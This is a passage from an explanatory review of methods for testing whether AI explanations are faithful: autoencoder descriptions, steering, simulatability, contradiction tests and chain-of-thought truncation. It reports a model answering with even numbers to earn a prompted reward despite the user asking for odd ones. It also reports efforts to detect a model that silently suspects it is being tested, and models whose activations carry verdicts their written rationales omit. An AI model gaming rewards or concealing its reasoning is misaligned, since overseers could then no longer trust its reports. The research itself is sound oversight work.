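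The descriptions still contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, a description might name a source the text never mentions. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise looking for themes that recur across several tokens and checking them with other methods.

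This can work well. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, and in one case before the prompt contained any obvious cue. This led the researchers to look for and find faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

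Šekrst and Geld, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to treating a good reconstruction as evidence that the description is true. In their example, a description says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part to find the right activation. If so, deleting the second part would not lower the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would lower the score only if the new words led the reconstructor to a different activation.

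They contrast this with an experiment in which researchers asked an earlier Claude model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers believed that one internal feature represented Texas. When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If they had been wrong about what the feature did, the answer would probably not have changed to "Sacramento". Reconstruction does not test any such prediction about the model's behaviour.

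*How robust are natural language autoencoders* provides strong experimental support for the objection. It describes two of these systems, both trained on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One started from Claude's normal guesses, and the other started from guesses Claude wrote when told to make every statement about the text false.

| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
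| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second system came close to matching the first on reconstruction, although 99.3% of its claims about the text were still implausible. Reinforcement learning even made the first system's claims less plausible. The training does remove useless text quickly. When every initial description ended with a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage, that sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. But a false statement can remain if it helps the reconstructor.

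One likely reason is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. A system trained only on the final paragraph of each description, which covers that word, reached an FVE of 0.67, so a few accurate quoted words may account for most of the score. The experiment used one small model and much less data than Anthropic did, so the gap between score and accuracy may be narrower in larger systems. But in the same article's comparison, Anthropic's system for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE (0.61) and a far higher share of plausible claims (64% for themes and 24% for details). This also suggests that FVE is a poor guide to accuracy.

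### What the steering experiments add

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have evidence beyond the score. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ends in "grab it", and the descriptions at the end of the line suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They edited the description so that it referred to a mouse, with "house" and "cheese" in place of "habit" and "carrots". They then passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results, Δ, to the model's real activation:

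h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the change. With a strong enough change, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The method worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

In a second experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that the model would earn a reward for an even one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference between the original and edited versions, it gave odd numbers much more often. A random change of the same kind had less effect. This is better evidence than the rhyme experiment because the edit did not ask for odd numbers, whereas the word "mouse" in the edited rhyme description could have prompted the model directly. However, the original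 behaviour varied with small details of the prompt and did not seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public service.

Šekrst and Geld accept that these edits changed the model's behaviour, but reply that the evidence comes from steering, an independent test, and not from the reconstruction score. They also think the evidence leaves open what the state is, because a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions and a simple tendency towards even numbers could all respond in the same way.

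This seems right about the score. The steering results give some reason to trust these two descriptions, at least as a guide to what the model will do, but no reason to trust descriptions that nobody has tested. Šekrst and Geld suggest a practical extension of the check, in which a tester edits the part of a description that says what a state does. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score provides no support for that part. If it changes, the tester can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether the model behaves as the edited description implies.

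Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted individual claims from descriptions. Removing true claims harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones, and removing false claims on a related subject harmed it more than removing irrelevant ones. This could mean that reconstruction depends partly on whether the claims are true. Šekrst and Geld argue that it depends on how close the claims are to the right subject, and true claims are usually close. The data are noisy and cover only claims about the text, so they can't show whether the reconstructor distinguishes true from false claims about the model's own processing.

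Those claims matter most where they are hardest to check, as when Anthropic uses the descriptions to detect that a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Signs of suspicion became more common when researchers steered the model towards that suspicion, and generally less common when they made the test scenarios more realistic. But a state that only registered artificial-looking prompts might respond in much the same way, and no one can directly observe what the model suspects.

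### Information that the words do not contain

A tester can also read the model's activations while it writes an explanation, rather than the explanation's wording. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained small models to write a rationale followed by a claim that a program could check, such as whether a proof is valid. During training, a simple classifier tried to predict the program's verdict from the model's activations across the rationale, and the model was rewarded for making the verdict predictable.

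On short proofs, the classifier was right 100% of the time, compared with about 50% without the extra training. It reached 98.6% in a test with computer code. The claims about the code were correct, but the prose, though fluent, described unrelated algorithms. A person could not have reconstructed the code from these rationales, even though the activations for the same words contained the verdict.

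The activation at each word of the rationale can draw on everything before it, including the code, so the activations can carry the verdict even when the text doesn't express it. Decoding the verdict from activations therefore doesn't show that a reader could learn it from the explanation.

Poor text also does not mean that the activations had no effect. In a separate test on artificial data, Ananthula and Kumarappan copied activations from one rationale into another. In models with the extra training, the claim changed to match the copied activations in 73% to 89% of cases, compared with 31% in the ordinary model. This worked only in the first of the two layers, and they did not report the same test for the code explanations. The models in these tests were tiny or old, the largest being GPT-2, and the training pushed them to store the verdict this way. It is unclear how often a current model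 would do so without that training.

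## How do these tests compare with other measures of faithfulness?

Researchers also test explanations without hiding any evidence. They ask an observer to use the explanation to predict the model's answers to new questions, they contradict the explanation to see whether the answer changes, or they edit the reasoning the model wrote before answering. Any of these tests can give a different result from a recoverability test on the same citation.

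### Predicting what the model will do

Simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. If a model says it diagnosed heart disease because of the patient's age, an observer should expect a different answer for a much younger patient with the same symptoms. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, test this in four steps:

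1. The model under study answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The tester finds a similar question that differs in at most two details.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the original question and answer and predicts the answer to the similar question, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The model under study answers the similar question, which shows whether the predictions were right.

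The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.1 / 0.3, or about 33%. A score of 0 means the explanations did not help the predictor, and a negative score means they lowered its accuracy.

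Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, on matters such as whether a patient has diabetes or an employee is about to resign. Both questions in a pair came from the same dataset, because making the second question by altering the first can produce impossible cases, such as medically inconsistent patients. All 18 models they tested had gains of 11% to 37%. The average gain was 43% on diabetes but only 6% on moral dilemmas.

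Depending on the model, roughly 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

Madsen and colleagues noted in their study of self-explanations that observers might predict a model's behaviour from their own knowledge of the world and ignore the explanation. Subtracting the accuracy observers reach without the explanation removes much of this problem. But any sensible explanation might improve their accuracy, even one from another model. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The gain in accuracy fell by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points,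 depending on the family. They conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, which is reasonable because the gain fell in all five families.

The drop is small, though, since explanations by outside models kept 88% to 95% of the original gain (a calculation not in the paper). Most of the gain therefore does not require the model to have reported on its own process. The outside models may still have described its criteria correctly, because models that give the same answer often have similar reasons.

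### Contradicting the explanation

A deletion test needs something to delete, and a model's stated reason may be a general fact that appears nowhere in the input. Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FaithLM*, contradict the reason instead, and count the explanation as faithful if the prediction changes. An early version of the paper, *FaithLM* (2024), gives an example in which a model says that the positive poles of two magnets can't pull each other closer, because similar poles push each other away. A second model writes the opposite, that similar poles pull each other closer, and the tester adds this to the question. The first model now answers "yes", so its explanation passes. The score is

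fidelity = f(x) − f(x with the contrary statement)

where f is the model's score for its original answer.

The method can also improve explanations. The model that writes them receives earlier attempts with their scores and is prompted to write a better one. On three datasets, the resulting explanations scored higher than ordinary self-explanations and were closer to ones people had written. The early version tested this on Vicuna-7B and Phi-2, which are small and old by today's standards.

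One weakness is that the contrary statement gives the model new information. A model may accept a false premise about magnets regardless of what led it to its first answer. If the ferry model had guessed "an engine fault" and attached [A] afterwards, telling it that the engine was working normally would probably still change its answer. A well-informed model could cause the opposite error by rejecting the false premise and keeping its answer, even if its explanation had been accurate.

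In a theoretical analysis, Chuang and colleagues find that the score is a sound estimator of faithfulness, but they define faithfulness as a change in the prediction when someone contradicts the explanation, so their analysis doesn't answer either objection. A useful control would be to contradict an explanation that another model wrote for the same answer. If the answer changes just as often, the test shows little about what the original model relied on.

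### Editing the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A tester can cut this text short or alter it and see whether the answer changes. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut it off after each token and make the model answer at once. If the reasoning has T tokens and p_k is the probability of the final answer after the first k of them, their score is

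causal importance = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. The score is near 0 if the model was as sure of its answer at the start of the reasoning as at the end.

They measured this in Qwen2.5-3B before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. Causal importance fell on 19 of 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. They also tested whether another model, given the reasoning, would reach the same answer with or without the question. This score fell on 17 tasks. Adding both scores to the reward raised them without reducing accuracy.

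Causal importance can be low even when some of the reasoning mattered. If a model reaches its answer in the first tenth of its reasoning and spends the rest checking it, the score cannot exceed 0.1, however much the first tenth mattered. (This calculation is not in the paper.) But Yu and colleagues also trained the model to answer without any reasoning. On tasks where both scores had ended low, it did about as well or better this way, so the reasoning was probably unnecessary there.

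*RFEval* (2026) alters a model's reasoning, then checks whether this affects the outcome and whether the new answer is consistent with the new reasoning. Qwen3-32B passed both checks in 73% of cases and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in 56%. Both models' answers agreed with their reasoning far more often when the reasoning was left unaltered. So even when an answer follows from the written reasoning, the reasoning may not have produced it.

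An answer can also stay the same after an edit because the model corrects the error. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model wrongly states a triangle's longest side as 16, then uses the correct length of 13 in a later step without comment. If a tester had inserted the 16, the correct final answer might only mean that the model had worked out the length again from the question. Deletion tests have the same problem when a copy of the hidden fact remains in the text.

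### The tests side by side

In the table, a deletion test, a contradiction test or a reasoning edit counts as passed if the answer changes.

| Test | What the tester changes | What the tester measures | Access needed | What a pass shows | What a pass cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation recovery | Hides the citation marker | Whether an annotator can put it back | The answer and its sources | The passage fits the statement | That the model used the passage |
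| Deletion test | Hides the cited span from the model | Whether the answer changes or becomes less likely | Control of the input; probabilities for finer scores | With good controls, that the answer depends on the span | That the span supports the answer |
| Reconstruction test | Hides the evidence from a reader | How much the explanation helps to restore it | The explanation and the evidence; activations if the evidence is an internal state | The explanation contains information about the evidence | That the evidence affected the answer |
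| Simulatability | Asks the model a similar question | How much the explanation helps an observer predict the answer | The model's answers | The explanation is a guide to behaviour on similar questions | That the stated reasons caused the first answer |
| Contradiction | Adds the opposite of the explanation to the question | Whether the answer changes | The model's answers; probabilities for finer scores | The answer is sensitive to the claim | That the model relied on the claim the first time |
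| Reasoning edit | Alters or cuts short the written reasoning | Whether the answer changes | Control of the reasoning text; probabilities for finer scores | The answer depends on the written reasoning | That the reasoning mentions everything that mattered |

A single citation can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose the ferry model receives passages A, B, C and D, where D is the harbour notice that repeats the engine fault. It writes "Passage A names the cause" as its reasoning and answers "an engine fault [A]". Suppose also that it actually took the answer from A, but would have used D if A had been missing. The likely results are as follows.

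| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Citation recovery | Pass | An annotator can match passage A to "an engine fault" |
| Deletion of A | Fail | The model finds the same fact in D |
| Reconstruction | Fail | The day and the operator's decision can't be guessed from "an engine fault [A]" |
| Simulatability | Fail | If A and D blamed a crew shortage instead, an observer would predict the new answer without the explanation |
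| Contradiction | Pass | Told that the engine was working normally, the model blames the storm |
| Reasoning edit | Fail | Without its written reasoning, the model still reads the answer in the passages |

The citation fails four of the six tests even though it supports the answer and identifies the passage the model used. These results are consistent because A was not necessary, the answer was too short to convey A's content, and the behaviour was too easy to predict for an explanation to help.

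All six results could be the same if the model had guessed the answer and added [A] afterwards. The clearest difference might be in the model's answer when A and D give a crew shortage as the cause. A model that reads the passages would change its answer, whereas one that relies on its guess might not. The simulatability score would not show this difference, because the explanation adds nothing to the observer's prediction in either case.

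### Why verdicts differ

Shanklin and colleagues give a formal account of how two measures can disagree when neither contains an error. In simplified notation, every measure they consider has the form

faithfulness = aggregate over altered inputs x′ of assessment(s(x), s(x′))

where s(x) is the model's score for its original output and s(x′) is the score for the same output on an altered input. Whoever designs the measure must choose which altered inputs to use, which responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Necessity and sufficiency, for example, differ in the first two choices.

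Their proof uses an imaginary model with four input features and a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations each assign an importance value to every feature. The table labels each explanation by its two highest-ranked features and gives its infidelity, which is the average squared error when its importance values are used to predict the four drops in score.

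| Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Score with only those two kept (higher is better) | Fall when those two are removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 7 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 6 | 19 |

Each explanation ranks first on one measure. Removing feature 1 or feature 2 alone has the largest effect, but those features are almost useless without the other two. The explanation that perfectly predicts the effects of single removals therefore ranks last on the other two measures.

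Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the measures define the same general idea in different ways. More accurate measurement would therefore not remove the disagreement. A list of highlighted words doesn't specify whether the model needed those words or whether they were enough, so a tester has to decide which claim to test. The paper's proof covers only highlighted words and importance values, but citations have the same ambiguity. "[A]" could mean that the model needed passage A, that A was enough, or that the model happened to read the fact there.

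### How often measures disagree in practice

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested explanations that rank the words of an input by importance. They kept the top 20% of words and removed the rest, then did the same with 50 random selections of the same size. An explanation's win rate is the share of random selections it beats at preserving the model's prediction. They tested seven small language models on four English datasets with two explanation methods, a total of 56 configurations.

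The win rate was below 50% in 18 of the 56. Basu and Chakraborty describe these as worse than random, which is too strong for many of them. Six had win rates between 47% and 50%, about what random words would score, and only two were below 40%. Fourteen of the 18 used the same method, which ranks words by gradients (how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word) and often put function words such as "a" first. The result is still bad for these explanations, since a useful ranking should clearly beat random words.

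The results also depended on how words were removed. When Basu and Chakraborty replaced the unwanted words with words from other examples instead of deleting them, one explanation's win rate fell from 86% to 43%. In five of 28 configurations, the choice between deleting and replacing moved the win rate across 55%, the threshold they treat as positive evidence. For another model on the same dataset, both methods gave about 77%, which is much better evidence that the explanation is faithful.

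They also compared their win rates with ERASER's necessity score on step-by-step reasoning from ten frontier models. The two measures disagreed in 44% of 120 configurations, and in 92% of those cases only ERASER gave a positive result. In one configuration, removing the supposedly important material gave a necessity score of 0.95, but the win rate was only 19%, so removing random material usually did more damage. The rate of disagreement depends on the threshold chosen for each score, but the example is a good reason to require a random baseline.

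Plausibility did not predict faithfulness in this study. The overlap between the model's top words and the words that people had marked as important had almost no correlation with the win rate (below 0.04 in absolute value). This result comes from three models on one dataset, with about 400 examples each, which may be too few to detect a weak correlation. It is consistent with Jacovi and Goldberg's view that human judgement can measure only plausibility.

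Tests of written reasoning seem to agree when they make the same change and differ only in how they score it. In *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), three ways of scoring the same alterations had correlations of at least 0.67 with each other. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) found correlations of only about 0.10 to 0.30 between a test that alters a model's internal features and tests of other kinds, though it compared them on only one model and one dataset.

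Weak correlations between tests don't show which one is right, and there is no agreed standard to check them against. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tries to supply one by comparing several scores on two models whose faithfulness should differ, judging by what they put into words. All the scores distinguished the models, but one measure of necessity ranked them in the reverse of the expected order. Either that measure is faulty or what a model puts into words is a poor standard. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) notes that it is unclear how mentioning a known influence relates to whether the written reasoning affects the answer.

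### Must a faithful explanation name causes?

Some of the disagreement comes from different views of what a faithful explanation has to do. Barez and colleagues require it to identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they led to the output. For a chain of thought, they also require that the conclusion depend on the written steps. Mayne, Kang and colleagues, in a post about their paper, reject this last requirement. They use prediction to test whether the explanation describes the model's reasoning correctly, even if writing it down didn't help produce the answer.

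The best argument for requiring explanations to identify causes is that an explanation can predict a model's answers well and still be wrong about how the model reaches them. Barez and colleagues describe a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Its internal activity combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. The explanation it gave when asked was the school method of carrying digits from one column to the next. An observer who believed this explanation would correctly predict the model's answers to most other sums, but would look in the wrong place for the cause of an error.

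Such mistakes could be harmful. In another of their examples, a self-driving car detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, and its explanation reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers would try to fix the detection when the fault is in the classification. Barez and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning. It labeled 21.7% of them as relying on the written reasoning as an account of what the model had actually done, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

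One reason to judge explanations by how well they predict a model's behavior is that people often want to know how the model will treat the next patient or applicant. A tester can also check a prediction directly, whereas nobody can observe all the causes of an answer. Mayne and colleagues add that as models improve, they will do more of their reasoning in a single pass through the network, before writing anything. A model that solved a problem this way and then described its method accurately would fail every truncation test.

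They also point out that a popular test of causes is becoming less useful. Testers plant a hint, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", and check whether a model that follows the hint admits it. Recent models rarely follow such hints, so there is little to measure. Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that wrong suggestions rarely swayed frontier models.

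*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that hint tests wrongly count omissions as misdescriptions. Every explanation is a summary, and one that omits the hint might still let an observer reproduce the answer. Barez and colleagues accept that an explanation need not describe every computation, so the disagreement here is about which omissions matter.

Their remaining requirement, that the reasoning be logically sound, is harder to defend, because a faithful account of bad reasoning ought to include its flaws. They write that soundness isn't strictly necessary, since a model can reason badly, but still list it among the jointly necessary conditions.

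The two sides could agree more often if testers chose the new inputs carefully. If a hint changed the answer, removing it should change the answer back, but an observer given an explanation that never mentioned the hint would probably fail to predict this. A prediction test would catch the omission only if it included inputs with the hint removed. Mayne and colleagues' test can catch some errors like this because its paired questions differ in only one or two details, so an explanation that credits the wrong detail will often mislead the observer.

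Prediction tests cannot distinguish between methods that give the same answers on the tested cases, such as two ways of adding the same numbers. This matters little to someone who only needs to anticipate ordinary cases, but more to someone who wants to repair the model or use it in unfamiliar conditions.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) sets a stricter standard than either side. Even if an explanation names the true cause of an answer, that cause may not have influenced the computation that produced the explanation. The model could have named it because explanations usually mention such things. Hint tests and FaithLM cannot detect this because they examine only text and behaviour.

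### Choosing a test

Shanklin and colleagues recommend choosing a measure by what the explanation is for. Their example is the reasons that US lenders must give when they reject an application. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments independently add 3, and recent credit inquiries independently add 2.5. A method that splits joint effects evenly assigns 2 each to the credit history and the credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons would name the missed payments and the inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. The notice ranks the factors' shares of the score reasonably, but it is a poor guide for an applicant looking for an error in the record.

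Someone checking a cited report needs to know whether the sources support its statements. It hardly matters whether the model used them, so a deletion test is of little use. The best method is to read each important statement in context and compare it with the cited passage. In a long report, citation recovery can help find misplaced citations, but it should not replace this comparison.

An auditor of a retrieval system usually wants to know whether the answers depend on the documents, especially if the documents change often. The most direct test is to change a fact in every copy and see whether the answer changes to match. Deletion tests can add to this if the auditor controls for copies and for the amount of text removed. Because Basu and Chakraborty's verdicts sometimes reversed with the method of removal, it is worth trying both deletion and replacement, and being cautious where the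 results differ. The auditor also needs to check separately whether the documents support the answers.

The choice of measure depends on what a researcher plans to do with the model's written reasoning. If they want to monitor it for signs of trouble, they should cut it short and edit it to see whether the model needs the written reasoning to reach its answers. If they want to predict how the model will treat new cases, simulatability is a more direct measure, provided the test questions resemble those cases. Testing a claim about a particular internal step, such as carrying a digit, requires evidence from inside the model. The researcher can alter the activations that supposedly represent the carried digit and check whether the sum changes as the explanation implies.
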